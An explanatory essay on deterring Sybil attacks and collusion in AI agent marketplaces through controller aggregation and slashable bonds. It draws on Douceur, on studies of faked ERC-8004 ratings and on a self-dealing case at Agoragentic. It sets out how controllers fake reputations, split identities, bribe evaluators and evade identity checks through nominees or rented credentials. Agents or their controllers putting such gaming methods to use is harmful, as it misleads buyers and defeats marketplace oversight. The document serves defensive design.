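# Grouping AI agent identities by controller and requiring bonds to deter Sybil attacks and collusion

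## Sybil attacks, collusion and the parts of the defence

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in steps. It plans, acts through software tools, checks the outcome and tries again. Some agents now sell work, hire other agents and rate them afterwards. Each does so under an agent identity, the account, key or registry entry where its record builds up. The controller is the person or organisation that directs the agent and gains from what it does. Some writers call the controller the "principal", as in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government.

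In a Sybil attack, one controller uses many identities to gain influence or rewards meant for many independent participants. The controller can use them to praise a product, win a vote or claim a free quota many times, and a seller with a bad record can return under a new name. In collusion, agents with different controllers coordinate against the rules, which can achieve some of the same results.

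Two defences, controller aggregation and bonds, work together against these problems. Controller aggregation applies limits, votes, reputation and penalties to all of a controller's identities together. A bond is money or other collateral that a controller locks before its agent acts and gets back if nobody finds a fault. Blockchain writers usually call it a "stake". Slashing means taking some or all of the bond once someone has established a fault.

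In an imaginary marketplace, agents sell software patches (small code changes that repair a fault) for $120 each. An honest patch costs the seller $110 to produce, leaving a profit of $10. A fake, which passes the buyer's first tests but leaves the fault in place, costs $10 to produce, leaving a profit of $110. Cheating therefore earns an extra $100 per patch. The buyer can detect the fake only later, through integration tests, which run the whole program with the patch installed and continue for 30 days after payment.

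### Why an identity costs almost nothing

The attack takes its name from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur at Microsoft Research. The paper describes a simple form of identity that is still in use, which is a hash, or short fingerprint, of a public key. The owner signs messages with the matching private key, and anyone can check the signature. Nobody else can forge that identity, and it persists from one exchange to the next. But generating a key pair takes only a random number and some arithmetic, so the same owner can quickly make a thousand more.

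Public registries add a little structure and a small fee. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agent registries, and its contracts have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026). It has one registry for identities, one for feedback and one for requests to have work independently verified. Registering creates a unique token, and the agent's description, service addresses and feedback are all linked to that token's number (*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, 2026). The registry shows that one key holder owns the token, but not how many other tokens the same person owns. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the infrastructure for trade between agents, points out that binding identities to keys does not by itself limit what someone gains from having more identities.

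A fabricated reputation can cost as little as the identity it belongs to. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) puts the price at $0.0027 on Base, one of the blockchains that carry the standard. The standard leaves defence against Sybil attacks to whoever reads the registry. Someone posing as fifty customers once had to write fifty sets of messages, but now one program can operate all fifty accounts. Having many agents is common and often innocent, so a high count alone proves little. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

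### Douceur's result

Douceur had in mind peer-to-peer storage systems, which keep copies of a file on several strangers' machines so that one bad machine cannot destroy it. This protection fails if those machines are really one machine using several names. He therefore distinguishes an entity, the real participant, from the identity it presents, and asks how a participant who sees only messages could tell whether two identities belong to different entities.

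Without a trusted authority, there are two ways to check that identities belong to different entities. The first is to test each identity directly with a task meant to be too demanding for one entity to do twice at once, such as storing a large file or solving a computational puzzle. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass the test under ρ names, rounded down. For example, a company with a thousand times a hobbyist's computing power can pass as a thousand hobbyists. All identities must also be tested simultaneously. Otherwise, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another under different names, and there is no upper limit on the number of identities it can create.

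The second way is to accept any newcomer that q existing members vouch for. Once an attacker holds q accepted identities, it can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with the bare minimum of resources can present a different identity to each group of q members. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, that makes 100 identities. A system that was safe while fewer than a third of its identities were bad is then safe only while fewer than one entity in 300 is bad.

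Douceur concludes that a system without an authority can stop Sybil attacks only if all participants have nearly identical resources, everyone validates all identities at the same moment, and more participants vouch for an identity than there are bad participants in the whole system. He considers these conditions unrealistic at large scale. The alternative is an authority that certifies which participants are distinct. It can be explicit, like a company that issues certificates, or hidden, as in a storage network that identified machines partly by internet address and so relied on the body that assigns addresses. A hidden authority is risky because it can change its practice without knowing that anyone's security depends on it.

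The patch marketplace therefore needs someone to supply evidence about controllers, because the agents' behaviour on the network cannot establish who controls them. The result also applies to bonds, which are in effect a resource test in money. A controller with a hundred times the capital of the poorest seller can put up a hundred bonds. If the marketplace returned the bond at the moment of payment, the controller could use the same money to back one identity after another. Keeping the bond locked through the 30 days of tests prevents that reuse, though a rich controller can still afford many identities. The marketplace therefore cannot use bonds to count controllers, but it can use them to make each bad job expensive. Douceur's argument does not rule this out, because it concerns what a system can know about its members, not what an attack earns.

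### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

A bad record loses most of its effect when its owner can drop it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses who bears the resulting loss. In its model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each period, and a fraction α of the players leaves and is replaced by an equal number of newcomers. Each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

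Cooperation is easy to sustain when names are permanent. Players punish anyone who defected in the previous period, so nobody defects except by accident. But if new names are free, a player can defect, take the gain and return as an apparent newcomer. The whole population could deter this by ceasing to cooperate after any defection, but this works only in theory, because a single accidental defection would end cooperation for everyone.

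In the arrangement that survives, newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans defect against them just often enough to make changing names not worthwhile, and newcomers cooperate anyway. The average payoff then falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the turnover per period. The loss is about 5% when turnover is 10%, and about 11% when it is 20%. When the population is large and a small rate of mistakes persists, provably no other equilibrium does significantly better. An established name has to be worth clearly more than a new one, or its owner will exploit its reputation and then replace it. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to move value from newcomers to veterans. Some eBay sellers were already doing something similar, shipping at once to known buyers but waiting for a newcomer's cheque to clear.

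The dues look high in the patch example. A seller who delivers a fake and then discards the name gains an extra $100, so starting again would have to cost at least $100 to deter this. An honest seller needs ten jobs to earn that much. Buyers could offer unknown sellers a lower price, but at $100 a patch an honest newcomer loses $10 on every job and a cheat still makes $90.

Friedman and Resnick consider replacing the dues with an entry fee for each name. Because people differ in wealth, a fee high enough to restrain the rich shuts out the poor, and even the best compromise may shut out some poor people and fail to restrain some rich ones. In a footnote to the 1999 version, they mention the alternative of a bond for each new name, forfeited if a central authority finds misconduct. They consider the need for that authority a drawback, but it matters less in a marketplace that already has one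 to run tests and settle disputes. An honest newcomer also gets the bond back, so the lasting cost is having the money tied up, though someone without the money is still shut out.

They prefer a single permanent pseudonym per person in each "arena", such as one auction site. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity and signs the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. This restores cooperation to the level achieved with permanent names while keeping the person's real name private. It can still fail if someone obtains certificates with other people's identities. Controller aggregation is similar but looser, because a controller may keep as many agent identities as it likes and the marketplace counts them as one.

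### One controller with many names, or several controllers

Reid and colleagues illustrate the Sybil attack with identities A, B and C, which report good dealings with D. If one controller owns all four, controller aggregation lets the marketplace link the identities and disregard the three reviews, since the seller wrote them about itself. If A, B and C instead belong to three other companies, and D's owner has promised them praise in return, aggregation would not remove the reviews, because even perfect information about controllers would show four real participants.

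The same distinction applies in auction theory. Sun and colleagues reviewed classical designs in which a bidder cannot profit from bidding under several names. Those guarantees cover one economic participant under all its names, but not separate participants who collude, unless a further proof limits what a coalition can gain.

With a bond, a faulty patch can cost the seller money, whoever controls its identity and whoever helped. This works against collusion only if the colluders don't control every check. The weak spot is the evaluator, the agent or person who decides whether to accept delivered work. An evaluator with no bond risks only its future income from the role, so a bribe of that size can buy its approval. For a new identity, that income may be very small. This is a reason to require bonds from evaluators too, and to test the work again after they have approved it.

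A bond on jobs, though, is forfeited only when a job goes wrong. It doesn't stop a controller from using twenty identities to cast twenty votes or draw twenty free quotas, and only aggregation limits that. Aggregation also helps with splitting, in which a controller divides its money or activity among several identities to gain influence or reduce penalties. For example, a seller with twenty small accounts can abandon the one that gets caught, unless the penalty also applies to the other nineteen.

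Reid and colleagues treat it as a Sybil attack when an attacker compromises other people's agents and makes them act on its behalf, but this case fits neither the Sybil nor the collusion category well. The records correctly show many owners, and any bonds at stake belong to the victims.

### One patch, from registration to the return of the bond

A single job passes through seven steps.

1. The seller's controller registers an agent identity and supplies evidence of who it is. The marketplace links the identity to any others under the same controller.
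2. The seller posts a bond. The buyer places $120 in escrow, an account that neither side can empty alone.
3. The agent delivers the patch.
4. An evaluator tests it and accepts or rejects it.
5. On acceptance, the escrow pays the seller. An honest seller is now $10 ahead and a cheat $110. The bond stays locked.
6. For 30 days the buyer's integration tests run. They are the downstream check, the general term for any test made after acceptance; an audit, a replication or a customer dispute would also count.
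7. If no fault appears, the marketplace releases the bond. If it establishes a fault, it slashes the bond and enters the result on the controller's record.

The marketplace can carry out steps 4 and 5 as designed and still pay for bad work. Sun and colleagues tested this with the escrow contract of ERC-8183, a draft standard for agent jobs, using tasks in which an agent computes a document's fingerprint. When the evaluator's approval alone was enough to release payment, the contract paid for all 12 submissions that did not meet the requirements. When payment before the deadline depended on an objective check of the answer, it paid for none of them. A contract can check a fingerprint immediately because there is only one right answer. The marketplace needs step 6 because a patch may work in isolation but break something else in the program two weeks later.

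The downstream check will pass some dishonest jobs and fail some honest ones. The detection probability, p, is the chance that a dishonest job fails the check and leads to slashing. The false-slash rate, f, is the chance that a seller loses the bond on an honest job. Leaving false slashes aside, a bond deters a one-off fake only if p times the amount slashed exceeds the extra $100, so a weaker check requires a larger bond. But a larger bond also increases honest sellers' losses from false slashes. With a $1,000 bond, an f of 1% costs them an average of $10 a job, their entire surplus.

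## Measuring how much gaming there is and what it earns

The patch example assumes that a fake earns an extra $100. A real marketplace's operator has to measure that amount, the cost of faking a reputation, and the share of the record that is already fake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers much of this for the ERC-8004 registries. The researchers collected registrations, ratings and payments on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains from the standard's launch to 13 May 2026.

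### The price of a rating and the money behind it

An agent's score under ERC-8004 is an average of its ratings in the registry. The contract rejects ratings from the agent's registered owner, but the owner can send a little money to a new wallet (an account on the blockchain) and rate the agent from there. The contract sets no practical limit on the size of a rating. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, one new rating of (n + 1)τ − nm moves the mean to any target τ. With 20 ratings averaging 80, a single rating of 290 raises the mean to 90. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would lower that mean to zero.

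If ratings are capped at 100, the attack becomes more expensive as the honest record grows. Reaching 90 then takes n(90 − m)/10 ratings of 100, which is 20 in the same example. The cap would protect few agents at present, because rated agents have only two to seven ratings on average. Even with the cap, the median agent needed just one rating of 100 to reach 90. The attack therefore cost one transaction fee, and the median fee was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base.

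To estimate how much money a score protects, the researchers added up the payments that agents on Base had received through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request in digital dollars. The median was $0.70 per agent, 259 times the cost of moving the score, and the mean was $16.74. The researchers counted a payment only if a single agent had declared the receiving wallet, and they could not attribute money that passed through a shared escrow, so each agent's total is a minimum. But the median could rise or fall with fuller data, because it covers only agents with at least one counted payment.

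Past revenue also differs from what an attacker would gain, which is only the profit on the extra sales a better score brings. The study does not measure how buyers respond to scores. At $0.70, the typical agent is hardly worth attacking on its own. The mean is 24 times the median, so a few agents probably receive most of the money, and an operator should look at those first. The researchers recommend making influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for example with a slashable stake on each rating or a cap per funder.

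In the patch marketplace, a seller can produce its own reviews by buying its own patches. The $120 moves from one of its wallets to another, so without a fee each review costs only the use of the money while it is in escrow. If the marketplace charged buyers a 5% fee, each review would cost $6, and 20 perfect ratings would cost $120. Selling a fake patch to a buyer who would otherwise have gone elsewhere brings in the full $110 profit, so two such sales would cover the cost of the ratings.

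### How much of the record is suspect

By 13 May 2026, the three chains held 173,473 registered agents, most of them placeholders. The table gives the study's figures, except for the share of ratings from flagged reviewers, which is calculated from the study's counts. "Flagged" means that the researchers linked a reviewer to others through a common source of money.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
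| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41% | 96% | 93% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

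The last row shows the effect of removing every rating from a flagged reviewer. The study's main text gives slightly different figures for this row (15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%), but in both versions most rated agents on BSC and Base would have no reputation left to correct.

The share of reviewers who are flagged is a poor guide to how much influence they have. BSC has the lowest proportion of flagged reviewers, but those 45 or so wallets wrote nearly all of its ratings. On Ethereum, almost three quarters of reviewers were flagged, but they wrote well under half of the ratings. An operator who reports only the number of suspect accounts would wrongly rank Ethereum as more heavily gamed than BSC.

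Suspect ratings do not always raise an agent's score. Where an agent also had other ratings, the suspect ones raised the median score by 7.0 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 10 on BSC. The largest BSC group gave a score of 70 almost three times out of four, so the drop may come from a careless template rather than an attempt to harm anyone.

Ownership is also concentrated, but the pattern is harder to interpret. The researchers took the 50 addresses on each chain that had received the most new registrations. These 150 addresses had received 48,260 agents, or 28% of the total. The largest, on Base, received 6,975 agents for the Nookplot platform and then transferred 6,909 of them to distinct addresses. Another address held 605 agents, each tied to a separate service on the Olas platform. A platform that registers agents for its customers can therefore look like one controller with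 thousands of identities. Other cases remain unexplained, including single addresses that received 2,500 agents on Ethereum and 3,200 on BSC.

Moltbook raises a similar difficulty. The security researchers counted about 1.5 million agents and 17,000 people, or 88 agents per person. That average would fit a network where everyone runs about 88 agents, or one where most people run a single agent and a few run hundreds of thousands. A few people could outvote everyone else much more easily in the second network. The ratio also depends on when the count is taken. *Agents of Chaos*, a paper on how agents fail in realistic settings, reports that Moltbook had 2.6 million registered agents within its first weeks.

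Agent counts have kept rising. *AgentValve* reports more than 550,000 registered identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026, but that total may include markets outside the three chains, so it does not give a growth rate. The paper relies on the May data for Sybil reviewers. Ratings on Ethereum also grew. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, released in April, has 980 ratings from 197 addresses, about a third of the May totals. The average stayed at roughly five ratings per reviewer.

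### What a shared first funder can show

A new wallet cannot pay transaction fees until someone sends it some of the blockchain's own currency. The researchers looked up who had made that first payment to each reviewer and grouped reviewers whose funding traced back to the same address. If A funded reviewer B, and B funded reviewer C, then B and C belong to one group. They treated reviewers linked on one chain as linked on the others too. They excluded funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), which they regarded as shared infrastructure.

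Many people get their first cryptocurrency by withdrawing it from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from a single wallet. Two strangers who started with withdrawals from the same exchange wallet would then look like one group. If the exchange used the same address on several chains, its customers on all of them would be joined together. Leaving out smart contracts would not remove the exchange's wallet, which is usually an ordinary account with a private key. The study describes no separate treatment of exchange wallets and gives no false-positive rate. *AgentValve* appropriately calls the flagged groups "candidate" campaigns.

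The appendices do not deal with exchanges directly, but they do examine how linked reviewers behave. For each group, the researchers calculate how many different agents it rated per rating written, how often its members rated the same agent again, and how varied their scores and labels were. Strangers who happen to share an exchange should differ in all of these. The cases that the study describes look nothing like strangers:

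- On Ethereum, nine wallets wrote 90 ratings of only three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100. The repetition figures imply that every wallet rated all three agents, more than three times each on average.
- On BSC, 20 wallets wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, including 6,295 in one 24-hour period. They account for about three quarters of all ratings on the chain.
- On Base, 80 wallets each gave a score of 100 to ten agents. All but one then made no further transactions. In 56 of the wallets, the ten ratings followed exactly eight earlier transactions.

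The main method can undercount as well as overcount. It missed the Base group because a smart contract funded those 80 wallets, and the method does not count smart contracts as a shared source. The researchers found the group by tracing each funding payment back to the person or program that triggered it, which worked for 155 of the 157 reviewers funded through smart contracts.

The evidence of large-scale gaming is strong for BSC, where one well-documented group wrote most of the ratings. The Ethereum figure is less certain. Flagged reviewers there wrote fewer than three ratings each on average, while the others wrote about eleven. A low count could come from ordinary customers who share an exchange or from throwaway wallets. The study also found that flagged ratings reached 81% of the Ethereum agents that had a valid file and a service. Among those agents that also had other ratings, removing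 the flagged ones lowered the median score by 15.9 points. The researchers take this as a sign that attackers choose the most attractive targets. But satisfied customers would produce much the same pattern, since only agents that offer a service can have customers.

Depending on the chain, between 95% and 100% of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made a payment of the type that x402 uses. About 770 ratings on Base do declare a proof of payment, but flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. The researchers conclude that the declaration means little, because anyone can fill in the field.

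Their appendix on payments complicates this conclusion. It traces 669 of the declared proofs to real transactions, so at least 600 flagged ratings refer to a payment someone made. The method may have flagged paying customers, or the reviewers may have paid themselves or copied the reference of someone else's payment from the public record. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

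An operator could help with the exchange problem by counting all the wallets a funder has ever funded, including those that never rated anyone. If a funder paid 20 wallets and all 20 became reviewers of the same few agents, they probably share a controller. If it paid two million wallets and 20 became reviewers, the shared funder is almost no evidence that they do.

### Thirty buyers for one seller

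Agoragentic, a marketplace where agents pay each other small sums per call, says that in March 2026 it found real payments from one controller to itself. All the figures that follow come from the operator's own account.

The marketplace opened on 28 February. Two days later, an agent named Revenue Cell 27b3 listed 15 services at the minimum price of one cent per call. In under four hours, 30 buyer accounts made 6,039 calls to those services and bought nothing from anyone else. (The operator's breakdown by group adds up to 6,052.) These calls made up 96% of all calls on the marketplace. The seller passed the threshold of 100 successful calls for an "Audited" rating because the marketplace counted every call, no matter who paid for it.

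The whole campaign cost the attacker about $3 in fees. The attacker paid one cent per call, but the marketplace credited $0.0095 of that to the seller, which the attacker controlled, and kept $0.0005 as a fee. The 100 calls behind the "Audited" rating therefore cost five cents. The operator's estimate of about $60 is too high because it counts the full cent per call. After discovering the scheme, the operator banned the seller, kept its $5 bond and emptied the accounts, so the attacker lost about $8 plus any money still in those accounts.

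The attacker's potential gain is much less clear. Genuine sales across the marketplace totaled only two or three dollars, and the operator reports no theft from other users. The false record would have become valuable only later, if real customers had arrived and trusted it. Measuring current losses would have put the damage near zero, although almost every public statistic about the marketplace was wrong.

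Agoragentic had already written five fraud detectors but had not connected them to its job scheduler, and someone found the scheme through a manual audit of the database. The operator says that the detector for groups of new accounts would have caught the 30 buyers on its first scan, since five of them appeared within 17 seconds. But the operator's figures suggest that it might have missed most of the activity. The 17 accounts created in the three largest bursts made only 892 calls, while nine accounts created over 106 minutes made 5,016. The only trait all 30 shared was buying from a single seller, which a more careful attacker could have hidden with a few one-cent purchases elsewhere.

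### What to estimate before designing a scheme

The ERC-8004 and Agoragentic figures measure fabricated activity and praise, not how often agents deliver bad work or how often a later check would catch it. The researchers saw no live deployment of ERC-8004's verification registry, so an operator who plans to use bonds has to collect that information separately.

The delay before a check finishes matters as much as the gain from one job. Suppose a controller sells five patches a day and the integration tests take the full 30 days to find a fault. The controller could then have 150 fake patches under test at once and gain an extra $15,000 before the first slashing. Splitting the sales among ten identities would make each account look small without changing that total.

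| Quantity | How to get a first estimate | In the patch marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Influence per controller | Link the active identities, then add up their ratings, votes and sales | Needs data from the marketplace |
| Errors in the links | Investigate a random sample of linked and unlinked pairs by hand | Needs data from the marketplace |
| Cost of one fake rating | Add the fees that do not come back, the cost of any work and the cost of tying up money | $6 with a 5% buyer's fee, plus the cost of tying up $120 |
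| Ratings needed to change what buyers do | Compare sales just above and just below a score or badge threshold | 20 to reach a score of 90, starting from 20 ratings that average 80 |
| Gain from one bad job | Compare the profit on honest and dishonest work | $100, or $110 if the seller would not otherwise have had the sale |
| Bad jobs possible before the first slashing | Multiply the controller's daily sales by the time that checks take | Up to 150 at five sales a day |
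| Detection probability (p) and false-slash rate (f) | Submit patches already known to be faulty or sound and record the outcome | Needs a trial |

Complaints and past slashings are not enough to estimate p, because an uncaught fake looks like an honest job in the records. The operator also has to submit known fakes, and a small number of them gives only a rough estimate. If 12 out of 20 fail the integration tests, the best estimate of p is 60%, but the true value could plausibly be between about 36% and 81%.

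## Deciding which identities share a controller

A marketplace that counts controllers has to know who controls each identity. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025), a paper on markets for bundles of goods, represents this with a function π that assigns every identity i to exactly one owner, π(i). Two identities i and j share a controller when π(i) = π(j). The paper can take π as given, but a real marketplace has to infer it from documents, payments and behaviour. It also has to decide what to do when more than one owner is plausible, for example when one company pays for an agent and another gives it instructions.

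### What counts as control

Futures regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, because a trader could get round a cap on contracts by opening several accounts. A notice in the Federal Register (2013) summarises three grounds for adding up accounts under the US rule, 17 CFR 150.4: a person controls the trading decisions, owns 10% or more of the account or position, or acts with others under an express or implied agreement. The CFTC, the US futures regulator, revised the rule with effect from February 2017 but kept ownership and control as its basis. *Position Limits*, guidance from the exchange operator CME Group, gives the same test of 10% ownership or control of trading.

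Grouping businesses by ownership alone would join some that have no say in each other's trading, so the rules contain exemptions. One covers firms that let an independent manager trade their clients' positions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the manager must make all the trading decisions without the firm's day-to-day direction, and the firm may keep only the minimum control it needs to supervise. Another exemption covers a company that owns part of a second company but trades separately from it. The two must keep their trading decisions secret from each other and may not share the staff who make them. An owner can't qualify just by not asking about the other company's trading, because the CFTC treats it as aware of that trading if it can in effect control the company or routinely sees the relevant information.

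Similar behaviour has a limited role in these rules. Daly and Preiserowicz explain in *Recent CFTC Rule Changes* that the 2017 version also adds positions together when the trading is "substantially identical". This applies to someone who holds or controls positions in several accounts or funds that follow the same strategy, not to strangers who happen to trade alike.

Contracts can also hide who is in control. In the US spectrum auction of 2014–15, two small companies, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, bid for radio licences and claimed a 25% discount for very small businesses. The satellite company DISH owned 85% of each, under contracts that described its stake as non-controlling. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) looked at who ran daily operations, set policy, paid the bills and took the profits. It concluded that DISH controlled both companies in practice and refused discounts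 worth about $3.3 billion. A federal appeals court upheld that finding in 2017 but told the FCC to give the companies a chance to change their contracts. The FCC found the changes insufficient, and the court agreed in 2022.

The patch marketplace could borrow from both cases. It would link two identities if the same person or company directs both, or owns at least 10% of the business behind each, unless the sellers show that they operate separately. A platform that only hosts agents for its customers would not count as their controller, just as a futures broker does not have to add up accounts that its customers direct. The marketplace would leave out the futures rule's third ground, an agreement between separate owners, because that is collusion and needs other remedies.

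### Verified legal identity

The strongest evidence comes from documents. A seller shows a passport or company registration, names the people who own and direct the company, and signs each agent's key. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) would require this link between agent and controller for entry to any market for agents. The marketplace checks the documents once per controller, so a hundred agents cost little more to verify than one. The cost is hardest on small sellers. If the check costs $20, an honest newcomer must sell two patches to earn it back.

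A controller can evade the check by paying a nominee to sign as the owner, or by setting up a shell company, which has no business of its own. If a nominee charges $300, the extra gain from three fake patches covers it. The documents are genuine in both cases, so checking them more carefully will not help. The FCC's questions are more useful here, and the marketplace can ask who instructs the agent, who pays for its computing and who ends up with the money.

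*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines an identity check with a public register on the Ethereum blockchain. An approved institution verifies the user, who then gets a contract on the blockchain that lists all of their agents. Each agent's identifier combines separate fingerprints of its program and settings with the user's number and a readable name. When someone operates the agent, a camera captures their face and software compares it with a stored template. The agent then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the underlying data, that the face matched and that the registered program ran.

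The researchers found that registering a user took about 390,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, and registering an agent took about 508,000. On a machine with an Apple M1 chip, proving the face match took 15 seconds and proving each turn of the agent's work took about 40 seconds. Checking a proof took less than a tenth of a second. They did not test the defence against Sybil attacks. They argue that identity checks make new identities costly and their owners accountable, which is reasonable, but they don't address how much it would cost to hire a nominee.

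The design also has two gaps. First, the institution confirms that a user is a real person or organisation, but the design doesn't limit each one to a single registration. The paper's example of a user is a laptop retailer's sales division, so a retailer with five divisions could register as five users. Second, the face check proves that two face templates match, but the software receives both as private inputs. Someone who has rented or stolen the agent's settings file could submit the stored template twice and pass without the owner present. Preventing this would require a camera that signs what it captures.

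### One credential per person

Proof of personhood is a way to show that an account belongs to a human who has not already enrolled. Reid and colleagues recommend issuing each human at most one root credential and binding every agent to one. Websites already approximate this with state documents, phone numbers or payment cards, but Reid and colleagues note that these methods are hard to scale.

World, the project formerly called Worldcoin, uses the iris instead. A device called an Orb photographs a person's eyes, and World checks that nobody has enrolled with the same irises before. The person then gets a credential, and World's AgentKit lets them register their agents' wallets under it. When one of these agents sends a request to a website, the website can check that a verified person registered the agent and recognise that person's other registered agents, without learning the person's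 name. The website could, for example, limit each person to one free trial, even if they run fifty agents.

World's claim of uniqueness applies only at enrolment. The iris scan cannot show who directs the agent afterwards, so the main weakness is that people can rent out their credentials. If strangers charged $10 each, a seller could get 20 apparently independent reviewers for $200. Marketplace fees for 20 perfect ratings would add $120, bringing the total to $320, which three extra sales of fake patches would cover. Even a perfect iris scanner would not change that cost. The useful test would measure how much people charge to lend their credentials and how often the marketplace detects this.

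Issuing one credential per person can also miscount controllers, because many of them are companies. A firm with 500 employees could enrol all of them and appear as 500 controllers. The marketplace therefore has to ask people whether they are acting for an employer and check their answers against company documents.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that proof of personhood does not transfer to agents because an agent has no body and copying one costs almost nothing. This is a serious problem for a system that treats each agent as a separate voter, but much less so for controller aggregation, which allows any number of agents and only requires identifying who is responsible for them.

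### Registration through an accountable user

A weaker arrangement lets only account holders register agents, without establishing that each person has a single account. In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built such a system for agents that run on personal devices. A user registers with an email address at a central service, the Provider, and an outside identity service confirms that the user is human. The user then creates keys for each agent and signs its name, device and network address. The Provider checks the signatures, records which user owns the agent and adds its own signature. Every agent's identifier begins with its user's identifier, so linking the agents of one account is trivial.

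Requiring every agent to have a unique identifier and a registration does not limit how many agents or accounts one person can have, although the paper counts Sybil attacks as prevented on that basis. The researchers tested eight attacks, including the use of expired tokens, tokens stolen from other agents and an agent trying to register copies of itself. The system blocked seven and limited the damage from the eighth, but none of the attacks involved one person opening several accounts. Someone with ten email addresses would pass a check for being human each time, so the outside service would also have to check for repeat customers.

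The Provider also makes little use of its records of which user owns each agent. Users can limit how often others contact their agents by rationing one-time keys. One sample rule allows 100 keys to each agent belonging to the user bob@mail.com. Because the Provider keeps a separate count for each agent, Bob could get 2,000 keys by registering twenty agents, if the recipient had issued that many. The Provider could easily use its ownership records to count by user instead.

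*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each agent to a human owner with a signed credential. It proves a theorem on "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", but the theorem covers much less than its name suggests. A remark after the proof explains that it applies only to an attacker who poses as an existing agent. The design relies on the cost of registration to deter the mass creation of new identities.

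Accounts also fail when someone steals an agent. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards, points out that a valid credential cannot prove that an agent is carrying out its registered owner's intent. Stronger identity checks at registration do not help, because the ownership record of a stolen agent is already correct. The marketplace has to notice the change in behaviour or hear about the theft from the owners.

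### Payment links and similar behaviour

Payment records are easy for the marketplace to check because it already has them. The study of ERC-8004 reviewers grouped wallets by the source of their first payment, which can group strangers who use the same exchange. The account that receives a seller's earnings is better evidence, because the controller gains nothing from a fake patch until the money reaches an account it can use. Two sellers with the same bank account very probably have the same owner, though a shared payment company could also explain it. The source of a bond is also useful evidence, because few people put up $1,000 for a stranger.

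A controller can avoid both links by giving each nominee a separate bank account and collecting the money later, outside the marketplace's view. But the controller then has to trust the nominees with its earnings and bonds, and the risk that one of them keeps the money grows with the number of nominees.

Behaviour is the weakest evidence. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), a protocol for agent registries, links identities that have largely the same endorsers. It measures this overlap with a version of the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of endorsers two identities share divided by the number who endorse at least one of them. A score of 0.8 is enough for a link. In the standard form of the measure, two sellers with ten endorsers each and nine in common score 9/11, or 0.82. If each gains one more endorser that the other lacks, the score falls to 9/13, or 0.69, and they are no longer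 linked. The paper describes its thresholds as heuristics and leaves open how well they perform under attack.

Similar patches are even weaker evidence of a shared controller, because unrelated sellers often use the same model. Ramil and colleagues classify a fingerprint of the model's weights as only a "partial identifier", since every agent built from the same release shares it. Sellers who use the same coding tool would also produce similar patches. A marketplace that relied on style would therefore link many innocent sellers, and it would miss a careful controller who used a different model for each identity.

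### False merges and false splits

A false merge treats separate controllers as one, and a false split treats one controller as several. Suppose the marketplace has 1,000 identities. One controller runs 20 of them, and each of the other 980 has its own controller. Only 190 of the 499,500 possible pairs share a controller. A behavioural test that finds 95% of those pairs and wrongly links 0.1% of the rest would produce about 180 correct links and 499 false ones, so almost three quarters of its links would be wrong.

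Chains of links make the problem worse, because a marketplace that links A to B and B to C will usually put all three under one controller. If false links are scattered at random among 1,000 identities, small groups start to join into large ones when about 0.1% of pairs are falsely linked. At 0.2%, each identity has two false links on average, and about 800 of the 1,000 end up in a single group. Real errors are less random and tend to cluster around shared exchanges, hosting companies and tools, so a false group may closely match one company's customer list.

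The two errors harm different people. Suppose the marketplace mistakenly links two honest sellers because they rent servers from the same company. If one later delivers a fake and the penalty extends to linked identities, the other could lose a $1,000 bond, which is the profit on 100 honest patches. Even without a penalty, the two would have to share one quota, and the marketplace would discard genuine reviews between them.

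A false split mainly harms buyers. Suppose the marketplace finds and bans 19 of the controller's 20 identities. If the controller can move its five sales a day to the remaining one, it still earns an extra $500 a day from fakes, so the bans achieve almost nothing. Limiting sales by new or little-known identities would help, because one identity could no longer take over the sales of the other 19.

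The marketplace should require stronger evidence for more serious consequences, because no single threshold suits both the risk of wrongly grouping identities and the risk of missing a shared controller. Similar behaviour could justify a closer look or a short delay before a review counts. Taking someone's bond should require documents showing shared control, a shared payout account or evidence that one party directs the identities. The marketplace should also avoid linking identities through chains of similar behaviour alone.

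### What a proof can hide

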